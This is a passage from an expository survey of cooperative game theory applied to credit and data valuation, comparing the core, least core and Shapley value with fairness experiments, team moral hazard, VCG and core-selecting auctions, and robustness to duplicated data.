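Camelia Bejan and Juan Camilo Gómez propose raising the grand coalition's value in the same way, but funding the increase by taxing the players themselves.

### Splitting into stable groups

Players can also split into smaller groups that each have a stable division, as in the method by Lee and colleagues described earlier. Such a split always exists, because everyone can work alone and a single player can't split further. But it may not last. In Game B, players 1 and 2 could form a pair and receive 45 each, leaving player 3 with nothing. Neither would gain by working alone, but players 2 and 3, who now have only 45 between them, could earn 60 together.

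A stronger condition, the coalition-structure core, requires every possible group to receive at least its value, even if its members come from different groups in the split. No split of Game B meets this condition, because satisfying every pair requires a total of 115 and no split earns more than 100. If the owners of the three data sets can all sell separately, they earn 60 each, and no pair or trio could do better. Their empty core is then a reason not to pool the data, whereas in Game B pooling brings the highest reward but needs 15 from outside to give every group at least its value.

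Bachrach and colleagues showed that an outsider who wants stability, but doesn't care how the players are grouped, pays least by supporting the grouping that earns the most. In Game B, keeping all three players together costs 15, while keeping players 1 and 2 as a pair and player 3 alone costs 25.

If the outsider nevertheless wants that pair, the cheapest method is to give the whole 25 to player 3, provided that player 3 stays out. Without this payment, player 3 would accept very little to join player 1 or player 2, which puts the pair at risk. With it, player 3 would lose 25 by joining either of them, and so could offer player 1 at most 55 and player 2 at most 35. Players 1 and 2 can already get these amounts by sharing their own 90. If the outsider paid only the members of the pair, players 1 and 2 would need 80 and 60 to resist player 3's offers, and the cost would rise from 25 to 50.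 Bachrach and colleagues found the same effect in the majority game, where paying the excluded player as well reduces the cost from 1 to 1/2.

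## The core and the Shapley value as rules for credit

In Game B the three pairs' deficits add up to 30 under any allocation, so a rule can only decide how to spread them.

| | Shapley value | Least core |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of players 1, 2 and 3 | 41.7, 31.7, 26.7 | 50, 30, 20 |
| Deficit of players 1 and 2 | 16.7 | 10 |
| Deficit of players 1 and 3 | 11.7 | 10 |
| Deficit of players 2 and 3 | 1.7 | 10 |

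The Shapley value here is exactly halfway between the equal split and the least core, as it is in any three-player game where single players earn nothing and the least core leaves all three pairs equally short. In such games the Shapley value depends on what the pairs could earn, but only half as strongly as the least core does.

### Which properties each rule has

The comparison below uses the egalitarian least core, the least-core allocation with the smallest sum of squared shares.

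| Property | What it requires | Shapley value | Egalitarian least core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares sum to $v(N)$ | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | Players who add the same to every group receive the same | Yes | Yes |
| Null player | A player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity | The shares in $av+bw$ are $a$ times those in $v$ plus $b$ times those in $w$ | Yes | No |
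| Core selection | The allocation is stable whenever a stable one exists | No | Yes |
| Coalitional monotonicity | If only one group's value rises, none of its members receives less | Yes | No |

*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the egalitarian least core keeps the first three properties but lacks linearity. It is symmetric because it is the least-core allocation with the smallest sum of squared shares. If two interchangeable players had different shares, swapping those shares would give another least-core allocation, and the average of the two allocations would have a smaller sum of squares.

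The egalitarian least core, with $\varepsilon$ not allowed below 0, is not linear. Suppose the same three players play Games A and B as one combined game. The pairs can then earn 140, 120 and 70, and all three together can earn 200. The Shapley value is (86.7, 61.7, 51.7), the sum of its values in the two games. The egalitarian least core gives an equal split in Game A and (50, 30, 20) in Game B, a total of (83.3, 63.3, 53.3). In the combined game it gives (70, 70, 60), so player 1 gets 13.3 less only because the games were combined. The surplus reward in Game A covers the shortage in Game B, which lets the rule move closer to an equal split.

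Yan and Procaccia remark that the two rules coincide in convex games, but Game A is convex and its Shapley value, (45, 30, 25), isn't an equal split.

The nucleolus equals the Shapley value in Game A. Delbianco and Tohmé (2026), in *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution*, prove that the two are equal in all the network games described earlier, in which a group's value is the total weight of the links between its members. They remain equal if each player also adds a fixed amount. In these games, the Shapley value gives any group and the players outside it the same surplus over their values. Moving reward from one side to the other would reduce one of these surpluses, so no other allocation treats the worst-off groups as well. Game B is not one of these games, because its pair values total 230 while all three players together earn only 100.

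### The case for the core

Yan and Procaccia first argue from markets for data that if scores serve as payments, every group of suppliers should receive at least the market value of its data, since otherwise it has a reason to withdraw. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) similarly interprets core shares as the prices a buyer must pay to ensure the data is available. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) prefers the least core for paying creators because it avoids systematically underpaying any group.

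This argument holds only if $v(S)$ is money that the group could earn. In data valuation, $v(S)$ is usually a model's accuracy, and *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) notes that such measures often have no direct relation to monetary value. For example, a data set that yields 60% accuracy may have ten possible buyers or none.

When data sets overlap, the core also tends to be empty, and then even the least core can't satisfy every group. Minimising the largest deficit is the best way to prevent departures only if all groups can leave about equally easily. Suppose that in Game B only players 1 and 2 know each other well enough to leave as a pair. The least core gives them 80 together, so they would leave to earn 90. The allocation (55, 35, 10) would keep them, although it leaves each of the other two pairs 15 short instead of 10. The argument is therefore strongest where the coalition values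 are real offers and the analyst knows which groups could accept them.

Yan and Procaccia also argue that a rule for credit can do without linearity. Researchers in data valuation usually defend linearity by treating each test example as a separate game, so that a data point's scores on the examples add up to its score on the whole test set. Yan and Procaccia reply that an analyst can define a single game on the whole test set instead. They add that the core is approximately linear. If no group's deficit exceeds $\varepsilon_1$ in one game and $\varepsilon_2$ in another, adding the two allocations leaves no deficit above $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ in the combined game.

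Li and colleagues give another reason to doubt linearity. They ranked four players by Shapley value and scored this ranking by adding players in that order and summing the group's value after each addition. They found two games in which the Shapley ranking was the best possible, but in the sum of the two games it was the worst. A random search found the example immediately, although the games are artificial and many of their values are negative.

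Still, the example of Games A and B shows that without linearity, an analyst can change the shares by choosing which test examples to score together. The least core provides no criterion for deciding which grouping is right.

The Shapley value also has a justification that doesn't use linearity. *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (Young, 1985) replaces both linearity and the null-player property with strong monotonicity. This requires that if a player's marginal contribution to every group is at least as high in one game as in another, the player's share is at least as high too. The Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule with this property. Anyone who chooses the least core must therefore give up strong monotonicity as well as linearity, and strong monotonicity is much harder to dismiss as a technical convenience.

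### How people divide joint earnings

Yan and Procaccia also argue that the core matches people's sense of fairness. They cite *An empirical test of cooperative game solution concepts* (Williams, 1988), which found more support for the core than for the Shapley value in observations from naturally occurring markets. But people in a market may accept a division they consider unfair because their alternatives are worse. The nucleolus also received less support than the core, although it is in the core whenever the core is non-empty, so the result doesn't favour every rule that picks a stable division.

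de Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, tested fairness more directly by asking people to divide money among others. In one version, 85 participants read about three musicians who could earn \$900 as a trio. Musicians 1 and 2 could earn \$800 as a duo, musicians 1 and 3 could earn \$600, and musicians 2 and 3 could earn \$400. Nobody could perform alone.

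| Division of \$900 | Musician 1 | Musician 2 | Musician 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Participants' average | 374 | 296 | 231 |
| Shapley value | 400 | 300 | 200 |
| Only stable division | 500 | 300 | 100 |

The participants took the duos' earnings into account, but their average choices were far from the core. Across six such games, those choices were 61% of the way from the equal split to the Shapley value. In two other versions, participants divided real money among three people, whose group values came from either quiz answers or chance. In both cases, the average choices were only 37% of the way to the Shapley value.

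These averages satisfied symmetry and passed most tests of additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums of games. They clearly violated the null-player property, which both the core and the Shapley value satisfy. Participants gave the third person \$11 to \$13 on average even when the other two could earn \$60 without them.

In all these games, players earned nothing alone. In *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, d'Eon and Larson (2020) varied what players could earn alone and asked crowdworkers to divide 60 pieces of gold among three characters in a video game. In one game, player A could earn 10 alone and player B nothing, but B and player C could earn more together than A and C could. The Shapley value gave A and B 25 each, while most participants who didn't split the gold equally favoured A. They seemed to give more weight to what a player could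 earn alone than to what that player added to a pair.

Only 11% of the divisions gave nothing to a player who contributed nothing. The participants also violated additivity, whereas de Clippel and Rozen's averages were consistent with it. Participants should have chosen the same division in games that differed only by an equal increase in every player's solo value, but they did so in only 58% of comparisons. Most of these matching choices came from people who always split equally. The setting may have encouraged equal splits, as one participant remarked that players of such games usually share their loot equally.

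In both studies, the people choosing the division had no stake in it, and the recipients couldn't leave. The results therefore provide little evidence about how long a division would last. They are better evidence about fairness than market data are, and they don't support Yan and Procaccia's claim.

Experiments in which the players bargain for themselves don't clearly favour the core either. d'Eon and Larson describe a 1954 experiment by Kalisch, Milnor, Nash and Nering in which groups of four to seven people bargained face to face. The groups often split the reward equally, and players in a strong position rarely exploited it. More recently, Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues found that a single-period bargaining procedure often led to allocations that support the Shapley value. Their work is part of research seeking bargaining rules that lead to a particular solution, so the result may depend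 on the procedure.

### When a more valuable group means a smaller share

Suppose players 1 and 2 each own a left glove, players 3 and 4 each own a right glove, and a pair of gloves is worth 12. All four players together earn 24. Since there are equally many left and right gloves, the core allows many ways to split each pair's 12 between the two owners, including the equal split of 6 each that the Shapley value gives.

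Players 2, 3 and 4 now find a spare left glove, which they can use only if all three work together. Their trio's value rises from 12 to 24, and no other group's value changes. Player 1 is no longer needed and can't receive anything in a stable division. But players 3 and 4 could each still earn 12 with player 1, so each must receive at least 12. That uses up the 24 and leaves nothing for player 2.

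| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules, before the find | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley value, after | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Only stable division, after | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Player 2 helped to find the glove and contributes at least as much to every group as before, yet loses its entire share. The Shapley value raises player 2's share to 7, but this division isn't stable, because players 2, 3 and 4 together receive 21 when they could earn 24 on their own.

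Arin (2010), in *Monotonic core solutions*, uses these values to prove a related result. With these values, choosing a different stable division at the start would not avoid the problem. Someone must have a positive share of the original 24. If it is player 2, the change above reduces that share to zero. If it is player 1, the share falls to zero when players 1, 3 and 4 find the glove instead. If it is player 3 or 4, the share falls to zero when that player and the two left-glove owners find a spare right glove. Every rule that always picks a stable division when one exists must therefore sometimes cut a player's share when only a group containing that player becomes more valuable. Adding players who contribute nothing extends the argument to larger games.

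Young proved in 1985 that with five or more players, any rule that picks a division in the core whenever one exists will sometimes lower a player's share when a coalition containing that player becomes more valuable. Housman and Clark (1998), in *Core and monotonic allocation methods*, extended the result to four players and found infinitely many rules that avoid the problem with three. The nucleolus is one of them, according to de Clippel and Rozen. Izquierdo and Rafels, in *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*, showed that picking a set of stable divisions instead of one doesn't help with four or more players. The least core and the nucleolus both have the problem in games of that size.

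The conflict disappears in convex games, where the Shapley value is both stable and monotonic. It arises when some players can replace others, as the spare glove replaced player 1's. Data sets can often replace one another in this way. Csóka and Pintér (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Fair Risk Allocation*, found a similar conflict in dividing a bank's risk among its units, where no method can always satisfy both the core conditions and strong monotonicity.

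Some core rules meet a weaker requirement, that no player's share falls when only the grand coalition's reward rises. Arin notes that the per capita nucleolus, which divides each group's deficit by its number of members, meets this requirement. The ordinary nucleolus can violate it, even in convex games. *On (non-) monotonicity of cooperative solutions* (Tauman and Zapechelnyuk, 2010) gives a four-player example of economic situations in which even this requirement isn't appealing.

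Most people seem to expect the stronger property. When d'Eon and Larson raised what one player could earn alone, 97% of participants gave that player at least as much as before, and when they raised the value of a pair, 77% gave both members at least as much. Izquierdo and Rafels quote Maschler's advice that anyone who considers monotonicity essential, for example because it provides incentives, should sometimes discard the core.

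### Players that cannot leave

*Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions* (Yan, Kroer and Peysakhovich, 2020) distinguishes between reading a rule for dividing rewards as a prediction of what people will agree to and reading it as a statement of what they deserve. The first reading doesn't apply to data points or input features, because they can't agree to a division or leave the group.

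Treating the suppliers of training data as the players, instead of the individual items, partly solves the problem because suppliers can withdraw their data. If three agencies supply 10,000 photographs, the groups that could leave are the seven possible groups of agencies, not the vast number of possible sets of photographs. An allocation could satisfy all seven and still give some set of photographs from different agencies less than its value, but no agency would have a reason to leave. This doesn't help if one company owns all the data, because then nobody can leave.

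Another answer is that the core is fair to groups. Yan and Procaccia describe it as giving each group its due, and de Clippel and Rozen mention a similar view, that the core respects the property rights of individuals and groups. This makes sense for people who have a claim to what they could produce without the others. Even for them, the core's fairness is disputable, because in the glove game it gives nothing to people who are useful but replaceable. The argument doesn't apply to inputs such as a postcode or a blood pressure reading, which have no claims and can't be wronged by a low score.

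A better reason to apply the core to features is that it limits how far an explanation can understate a group's importance. Delbianco and Tohmé measure a group of features by how much a model's predictions vary when only those features change. Suppose one feature alone produces 40% of the variance, another produces 20%, and the remaining 40% arises because their effects tend to rise and fall together. Any division that gives the first feature between 40% and 80% is in the core, and the Shapley value gives it 60%. In a model of mobile phone prices, they found that a common summary of Shapley scores gave ratings, storage and battery less combined credit than the variance those three features produced by themselves. This is a definite fault in the explanation, even though features can't leave a group as players can.

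Li and colleagues point out that because the scores have a fixed total, the core prevents the remaining players from receiving too much when it prevents a group from receiving too little. This reasoning fails when the total doesn't matter. Someone who only wants to rank data points can raise every score by the same amount until no group has a deficit, without changing the ranking.

Redundant features cause a more serious problem. Suppose a model can use a person's height in centimetres, in inches or in both, and its accuracy rises by 30 points in each case. The core would require a score of at least 30 for each feature, but there are only 30 points to share. Giving each feature 15 describes the situation well, but leaves each with a deficit of 15. When features overlap, a deficit may therefore reflect shared information instead of a mistake.

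It is also unclear why the worst-treated group should decide the scores. Li and colleagues show that the Shapley value and the least core both approximate a game by giving each player a score and estimating a group's value as the sum of its members' scores. Apart from a constant added to every score, the Shapley value minimises a weighted sum of squared errors over the groups. The least core minimises the largest deficit, meaning the amount by which a group's total score falls short of its value. If the players can leave, one large deficit can break up the whole collaboration, which is a good reason to focus on the largest. If they can't, the choice depends on how people will use the scores. An auditor who may ask about any combination of features has reason to limit the largest deficit, while someone who wants scores that are accurate for most groups has reason to prefer the Shapley value.

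The last possibility is that calling a set of feature scores "stable" is only an analogy. It is one by the standard of Garrido-Merchán, who separates exact correspondences between game theory and machine learning from structural analogies, in which two models share a form but their solutions don't carry over without further assumptions. The inequalities can still be read as limits on under-crediting, but the argument that people will leave if the scores violate them does not apply.

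## Stable pay, effort and honest bidding

The core takes every coalition value as given. In practice, what a group earns depends on how hard its members work, and whoever computes the values may have to rely on members' reports. A division in the core can therefore still give people a reason to slack off or lie.

Suppose two people work on a joint project. Person $i$ chooses an effort $a_i$, which costs that person $a_i^2/2$, and the output is worth $a_1+a_2$. Nobody can observe the two efforts separately. If they split the output equally, each person receives half of any extra output but bears the whole cost of producing it, so each chooses an effort of 1/2. Together they produce 1 at a total cost of 0.25, for a surplus of 0.75. With an effort of 1 each, they would produce 2 at a total cost of 1, for a surplus of 1.

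Working alone, either person would choose an effort of 1 and keep a surplus of 1/2. If $v(S)$ is the surplus a group could earn, the only stable division gives each person 1/2. Sharing the output equally leaves each person with 0.375, so both would do better apart. The core divides the surplus correctly but doesn't supply a pay rule that would lead people to produce it. The loss grows with team size. Ten people with the same costs and equal shares would each choose an effort of 1/10, for a total surplus of 0.95 instead of 5.

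### Holmström's theorem

Unequal shares lower the surplus further in this example. If person 1 receives 80% of the output, the efforts are 0.8 and 0.2 and the surplus falls to 0.66. The economist Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that no rule for dividing exactly the whole output leads to efficient effort. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof, which also covers rules under which pay jumps at some level of output.

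Suppose some rule does lead both people to choose an effort of 1. If one of them cuts their effort to 0.9, the output falls from 2 to 1.9 and that person saves 0.095 in effort. To deter this, the rule must reduce that person's pay by at least 0.095 when the output is 1.9. But pay can depend only on the output, which doesn't reveal who cut their effort, so the rule must reduce both people's pay by at least 0.095. Total pay would have to fall by at least 0.19, which is impossible under a rule that always pays out exactly the output, because the output has fallen by only 0.1.

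The same argument works for larger teams. Near the efficient level, a person who slacks slightly saves effort worth about as much as the output the team loses. To deter all $n$ people from slacking, total pay would have to fall by about $n$ times the lost output. The theorem holds even if the rule can fine people. It assumes that returns to effort never increase and that efficient effort is positive for everyone.

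### Breaking the budget

One remedy is to pay each person the full gain from their effort. If both people receive the whole output, $a_1+a_2$, both choose an effort of 1, but their total pay is 4 and the output is 2. Charging each of them a fixed fee of 1 reduces the total to 2 without changing their incentives. The budget then balances only when the output is exactly 2. If the output is 1.8, the two people receive 1.6 in total, and someone outside the team has to keep the remaining 0.2. If it is 2.2, they receive 2.4, and the outsider has to supply the extra 0.2. A learning agent trained on its difference utility has the same incentive, but the agents' credits don't have to add up to any particular total.

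Border also describes a scheme that never needs outside money. For example, each person could receive 0.9 if the output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. An effort of 1 then leaves each with 0.4, and anyone who does less gets nothing. However, if the output came to 1.9, the two people would want to share it rather than throw it away. If they expect to do so, the threat of getting nothing is not credible.

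An outside owner who keeps the 1.9 makes the threat credible. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* contrasts this with Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz's 1972 argument that firms exist to monitor effort in teams. In Holmström's account, shareholders are useful even if they monitor nobody, because they can claim whatever the team members don't receive.

The scheme has other weaknesses. The owner gets 1.9 if the team narrowly misses the target but only 0.2 if it succeeds, so the owner has a reason to want the team to fail. Neither person working is also an equilibrium, because if one does nothing, the other would need an effort of 2, at a cost of 2, to earn 0.9.

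Holmström's result depends on people's attitude to risk and on what the employer can measure. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) studies a "massacre" contract, which fines everyone except one person when output is low. This can balance the budget because that person receives the others' fines. If people dislike risk enough, the small chance of a windfall doesn't make up for the likely fine, so the contract can lead to efficient effort.

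Battaglini's *Joint Production in Teams* showed that measuring several kinds of output can also solve the problem. A budget-balanced rule can almost always achieve efficient effort if the number of output measures is larger than $m/(n-1)$, where $m$ is the number of kinds of effort each person chooses, added up over all $n$ people. For ten people with one kind of effort each, two measures are enough, but two people would need three.

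### Prices that reward honest bids

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, looked for pay rules that would lead the managers of a firm's separate units to report accurately as well as make the best decisions. The same idea of giving each person the full effect on the total works for auctions. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, bidders state what each item or package is worth to them, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total stated value. Each winner then pays the loss that their presence causes the other bidders:

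$$p_i = W_{-i}-\sum_{j\ne i} b_j$$

Here $W_{-i}$ is the highest total value the others could have had without bidder $i$, and $b_j$ is bidder $j$'s stated value for what $j$ actually receives. With one item, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

If the items that bidder $i$ wins are really worth $u_i$ to them, their gain is $u_i+\sum_{j\ne i}b_j-W_{-i}$. Bidder $i$ cannot affect the last term. The first two add up to the total that the auctioneer maximises if $i$ bids honestly, so no other bid can do better. Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* gives this proof. It also gives a version of Holmström's theorem that, if bidders' values can vary widely enough, the VCG auction is the only one in which honesty is always best, the items go where they are worth most, and losers neither pay nor receive anything.

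*Core-Selecting Package Auctions* (Day and Milgrom, 2007) gives an example in which these prices are unstable. Two identical licences are for sale. Bidder 1 will pay 10 for both together but nothing for one alone, while bidders 2 and 3 will each pay 10 for a single licence. Bidders 2 and 3 win. Without bidder 2, the other bidders could get a total value of 10, and with bidder 2 present they still get 10, because bidder 3 wins a licence. Bidder 2 therefore pays nothing, and by the same reasoning bidder 3 pays nothing either.

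The players in the coalition game are the seller and the bidders, and a group without the seller is worth 0. All four players together are worth 20, and the seller and bidder 1 together are worth 10. The VCG auction gives each bidder their leave-one-out credit, which is the most they could receive in any stable division. Bidders 2 and 3 each get 10, which uses up the whole 20. The seller and bidder 1 receive nothing, though each would gain if the seller sold both licences to bidder 1 for 5.

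The seller could also raise revenue from 0 to 10 by disqualifying bidder 3. If bidders 2 and 3 valued a licence at only 2.5 each, they should lose, but by agreeing to bid 10 each they could win both licences for nothing. One company could do the same by entering under two names. This concern is realistic, since Day and Milgrom report that several large telephone companies have had contracts with, or financial interests in, more than one bidder in the same US spectrum auction.

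The problem arises because bidder 1 wants the licences only as a package. If bidder 1 were instead willing to pay 5 for each licence separately, bidders 2 and 3 would pay 5 each and the result would be stable. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that VCG payments are stable for every possible set of participants exactly when each bidder adds less to the total as more bidders take part. The earlier result that games with diminishing returns have an empty core doesn't apply here, because the returns diminish only among the bidders. No group can earn anything without the seller, so giving the seller everything is always stable.

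### Core-selecting auctions

A core-selecting auction gives the items to the same winners but charges them enough that no group of bidders could make a better deal with the seller. In the example, bidders 2 and 3 must together pay at least 10, because bidder 1 offered 10. In 2007, Robert Day and S. Raghavan proposed choosing the stable payments with the lowest total, which here means any split of exactly 10. *Quadratic Core-Selecting Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions* (Day and Cramton, 2012) describes choosing among such payments by taking those closest to a reference point, such as the VCG payments. In the example, bidders 2 and 3 would then pay 5 each.

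According to *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules*, this Vickrey-nearest rule is used most often in practice, and is part of an auction format that had raised more than \$20 billion in over 15 spectrum auctions by 2017. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, 2025) lists Australia, Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom among the countries that have sold spectrum through core-selecting auctions. The United States used VCG payments in one stage of an auction that ended in 2017, and some winners paid nothing even though losers had bid competitively.

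When payments must be stable, bidders can gain by understating their values. Suppose bidder 1 still offers 10 for both licences, but bidder 2 values one licence at 9 and bidder 3 values the other at 7. The VCG payments are 3 and 1, which is 6 short of the 10 needed for stability. The Vickrey-nearest rule adds 3 to each, so the winners pay 6 and 4. If bidder 2 bids 8 instead of 9, bidder 3's VCG payment rises to 2, the shortage falls to 5 and bidder 2 pays 5.5. *A New Payment Rule for Core-Selecting Package Auctions* (Erdil and Klemperer, 2009) shows that whenever the VCG payments are unstable in an auction like this one, a winner who lowers their bid slightly cuts their payment by half as much.

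They suggest using a reference point that doesn't depend on the winners' bids. The last column below uses payments of 5 each or, if a winner bid less than 5, the nearest stable payments with the same total.

| Bids of bidders 2 and 3 | VCG payments | Vickrey-nearest payments | Payments with a fixed reference of 5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 7 | 3 and 1 | 6 and 4 | 5 and 5 |
| 8 and 7 | 3 and 2 | 5.5 and 4.5 | 5 and 5 |
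| 9 and 3 | 7 and 1 | 8 and 2 | 7 and 3 |
| 9 and 2 | 8 and 1 | 8.5 and 1.5 | 8 and 2 |

With the fixed reference, bidder 2 gains nothing by lowering a bid of 9 to 8, but a bidder whose value is 3 saves the full 1 by bidding 2. Erdil and Klemperer compare rules by adding up how much each winner saves per unit when it lowers its bid slightly. In this example, the sum is always 1 under the Vickrey-nearest rule and either 0 or 1 with a fixed reference.

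The choice of rule can matter a great deal to the winners. Erdil and Klemperer cite simulations of real auctions in which the lowest stable payments were about ten times the VCG payments, so different rules could divide up to 90% of the bill differently among the winners.

All the rules that choose the lowest stable total are also equally good when judged by the sum of what each bidder could gain by misreporting. Day and Milgrom show that the most a bidder can gain this way is their payment minus their VCG payment. With honest bids of 9 and 7, these maximum gains add up to 6 however the winners split the 10, and a higher total would increase the sum. However, a bidder who tries to gain the full amount has to bid close to the point of losing, and if both winners try it, they may lose together. If they bid 5 and 4, bidder 1 wins both licences, and the total value falls from 16 to 10.

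Once bidders bid below their true values, the payments are stable only relative to the bids. *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules* cites a proof by Jacob Goeree and Yuanchuan Lien that if the VCG outcome is unstable at the true values, no payment rule can produce a truly stable outcome in equilibrium. Day and Milgrom reply that an auctioneer, especially a government, has to be able to explain the result, and that it is hard to explain why a group of bidders who offered more money lost. They note that officials in New Zealand lost their jobs after second-price auctions sold spectrum rights for a tiny fraction of the winning bids.

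The defence is reasonable for a public sale, but it means that the core protects against complaints and doesn't guarantee that nobody could do better. The evidence on how people bid is mixed. Participants in one set of experiments cited by Erdil and Klemperer typically bid honestly under the Vickrey-nearest rule, although the equilibrium strategies calculated for simple cases are far from honest. *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules* compared 366 rules by computing how bidders would behave in equilibrium. Seven of them beat the Vickrey-nearest rule on efficiency, incentives and revenue in all 29 versions of a market with two items and three bidders. The best rules tended to give bidders with high values more reason to bid honestly.

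Day and Milgrom also argued that if an auction picks the lowest stable total, higher bids never reduce the seller's revenue. Lamy (2010), in *Core-selecting package auctions*, corrected this. The claim holds for two goods, but with three or more it can fail in every core-selecting auction where no other stable outcome would make all the bidders better off. A seller may therefore still have a reason to disqualify a bidder.

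### Using what the auctioneer already knows

The conflict between honesty and stability can disappear if the auctioneer knows something about the bidders' values in advance. Prasad and colleagues build on a version of the VCG auction that calculates each bidder's payment by replacing them with the weakest bidder they could be, rather than by removing them. In the earlier example, where every bidder offers 10, suppose the auctioneer knows that a licence is worth at least 5 to each of bidders 2 and 3. If the weakest possible bidder replaced bidder 2, the total value would be 5 + 10 = 15. Bidder 3 receives 10 of this, so bidder 2 pays the remaining 5. Bidder 3 also pays 5, and the payments are stable. Bidding honestly is still best, because a bidder's own bid doesn't affect the price they pay.

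If the auctioneer knows only that a licence is worth at least 3 to each of them, they pay 3 each, and the total falls short of the required 10. Prasad and colleagues prove that in this case no core-selecting auction can make honest bidding always best. If the known minimum is 6, the payments total 12, and infinitely many rules are stable and make honest bidding best, because the auctioneer can lower the prices a little without losing either property.

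When the payments fall short, they propose choosing the lowest stable total while charging each winner at least their weakest-bidder payment. With a known minimum of 3, each winner would pay between 3 and 7, instead of between 0 and 10. They prove that this minimises the total gain from misreporting. The method depends on the minimum being correct. If a licence is worth only 4 to bidder 2 but the price is 5, bidder 2 would do better not to bid.

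### Selling the same data twice

A bidder can enter an auction under two names, much as a seller in a data market can submit copies of the same data as if they came from different people. Day and Milgrom prove that an auction that gives the items to those who value them most is core-selecting exactly when no bidder can use extra names to gain more than their VCG payoff. This is because the core limits what a group can receive, and that limit applies to all of one bidder's names together.

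The core, if it isn't empty, also protects against copied data. Suppose the data sets of sellers A and B are useless separately but worth 80 together, so any split is stable. If A submits a copy under another name, this becomes the glove game with B as the left-glove owner, and the only stable division gives all 80 to B. Under the Shapley value, A's total also falls, but only from 40 to 26.7.

When data sets overlap, a seller can earn more by copying its own data. Suppose sellers A and B each have a data set worth 60 alone, and the two sets are worth 80 together. The core is empty, and the Shapley value and the least core both give each seller 40. The table below shows A's total payment when A submits the same data under several names. It includes the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's marginal contributions over all groups of other players, weighting each group equally.

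| Names used by A | Shapley value | Least core | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 40 |
| 3 | 50 | 60 | 30 |

The least core is the most vulnerable here because it limits the deficit of every single player, and each copy counts as a player who could earn 60 alone. With three names, A receives the full 60 that the data would be worth without B. A's total Shapley value also approaches 60 as the number of copies grows, because at least one of A's names becomes more likely to arrive before B.

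Han (2021), in *Game-theoretic Payoff Allocation in Multiagent Machine Learning Systems*, proved that this pattern holds whenever returns diminish. Copying increases a seller's total Shapley value, but their total Banzhaf value stays the same after the first copy and doesn't rise with further copies. Extra copies shift the Shapley value's weight towards small groups, where contributions are largest. Han also tested copying on image data, with one of five sellers submitting up to three copies, and found that marginal contributions did shrink as groups grew.

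The Banzhaf value resists copying because its payments don't have to add up to the whole reward. When A uses two names, A receives 40 and B receives 30, which leaves 10 of the 80 unpaid. If the buyer scales the payments up to 80, A gets 45.7 and again gains from copying. Even without scaling, A's copy lowers B's payment by 10, so a seller could still use copying to hurt a competitor.

If a rule always pays out the whole reward and treats identical players equally, a player can sometimes gain by adding a copy of its data under another name. Suppose A and B have the same data, worth 80, and a second copy adds nothing. The rule must give them 40 each. If A adds a copy under another name, the rule must give three identical players 26.7 each, and A collects two of those shares, or 53.3. The Shapley value, the nucleolus and the egalitarian least core all have this problem. Leave-one-out credit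 removes the gain from copying, but only because it pays A and B nothing even when both are honest.

A buyer who can verify identities can avoid the problem by treating each seller as one player, however many files they submit. This doesn't help if A gives a copy to a friend who registers as a genuine seller. Removing exact duplicates would catch that copy, but not one that A had altered slightly.

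## Finding stable divisions from samples

A hundred players form about $10^{30}$ groups. The linear programs for the core and the least core have one condition for each group, so no computer can write them out in full for a game of that size. Finding out each group's value can be even harder. In *Learning Cooperative Games*, Balcan, Procaccia and Zick (2015) give the example of a department head who wants to divide bonuses so that every group of employees receives at least its value. The head would have to know what each group would have produced without the other employees. Balcan and colleagues think this lack of information, much more than computing time, keeps such rules from wider use.

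### Checking a random sample of groups

The remedy is to draw some groups at random, learn only those groups' values, and solve a small linear program for the lowest payments that satisfy all of them. The payments will probably satisfy most other groups as well, as long as those groups are drawn from the same distribution as the sample.

To see why, take an allocation that underpays more than 1% of all groups. The chance that 1,000 random groups include none of the underpaid ones is less than $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. This isn't yet a proof, because the analyst chooses the allocation after seeing the sample, and one of the many bad allocations might fit it by luck. But an allocation consists of only $n$ numbers, which limits how closely anyone can fit it to a sample. The number of groups needed therefore grows in proportion to $n$ instead of $2^n$. *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based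 Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* (2019) derives the same result from a general measure of how flexible a type of solution is. For the core, this measure is at most $n$.

Balcan and colleagues proved that the method works for every game. If the core is empty, the payments add up to no more than the least total that would satisfy every group. Finding a mostly stable division can be much easier than learning the game itself, which earlier work had shown can take an exponential number of samples for all-or-nothing games.

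Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii (2017), in *Statistical Cost Sharing*, worked out how many samples are enough when the core is not empty. One of their examples is a phone whose apps share the battery. Two apps that need the phone's location at the same moment can use one reading, so they use less power together than they would separately. The phone records power use only for combinations of apps that have run together.

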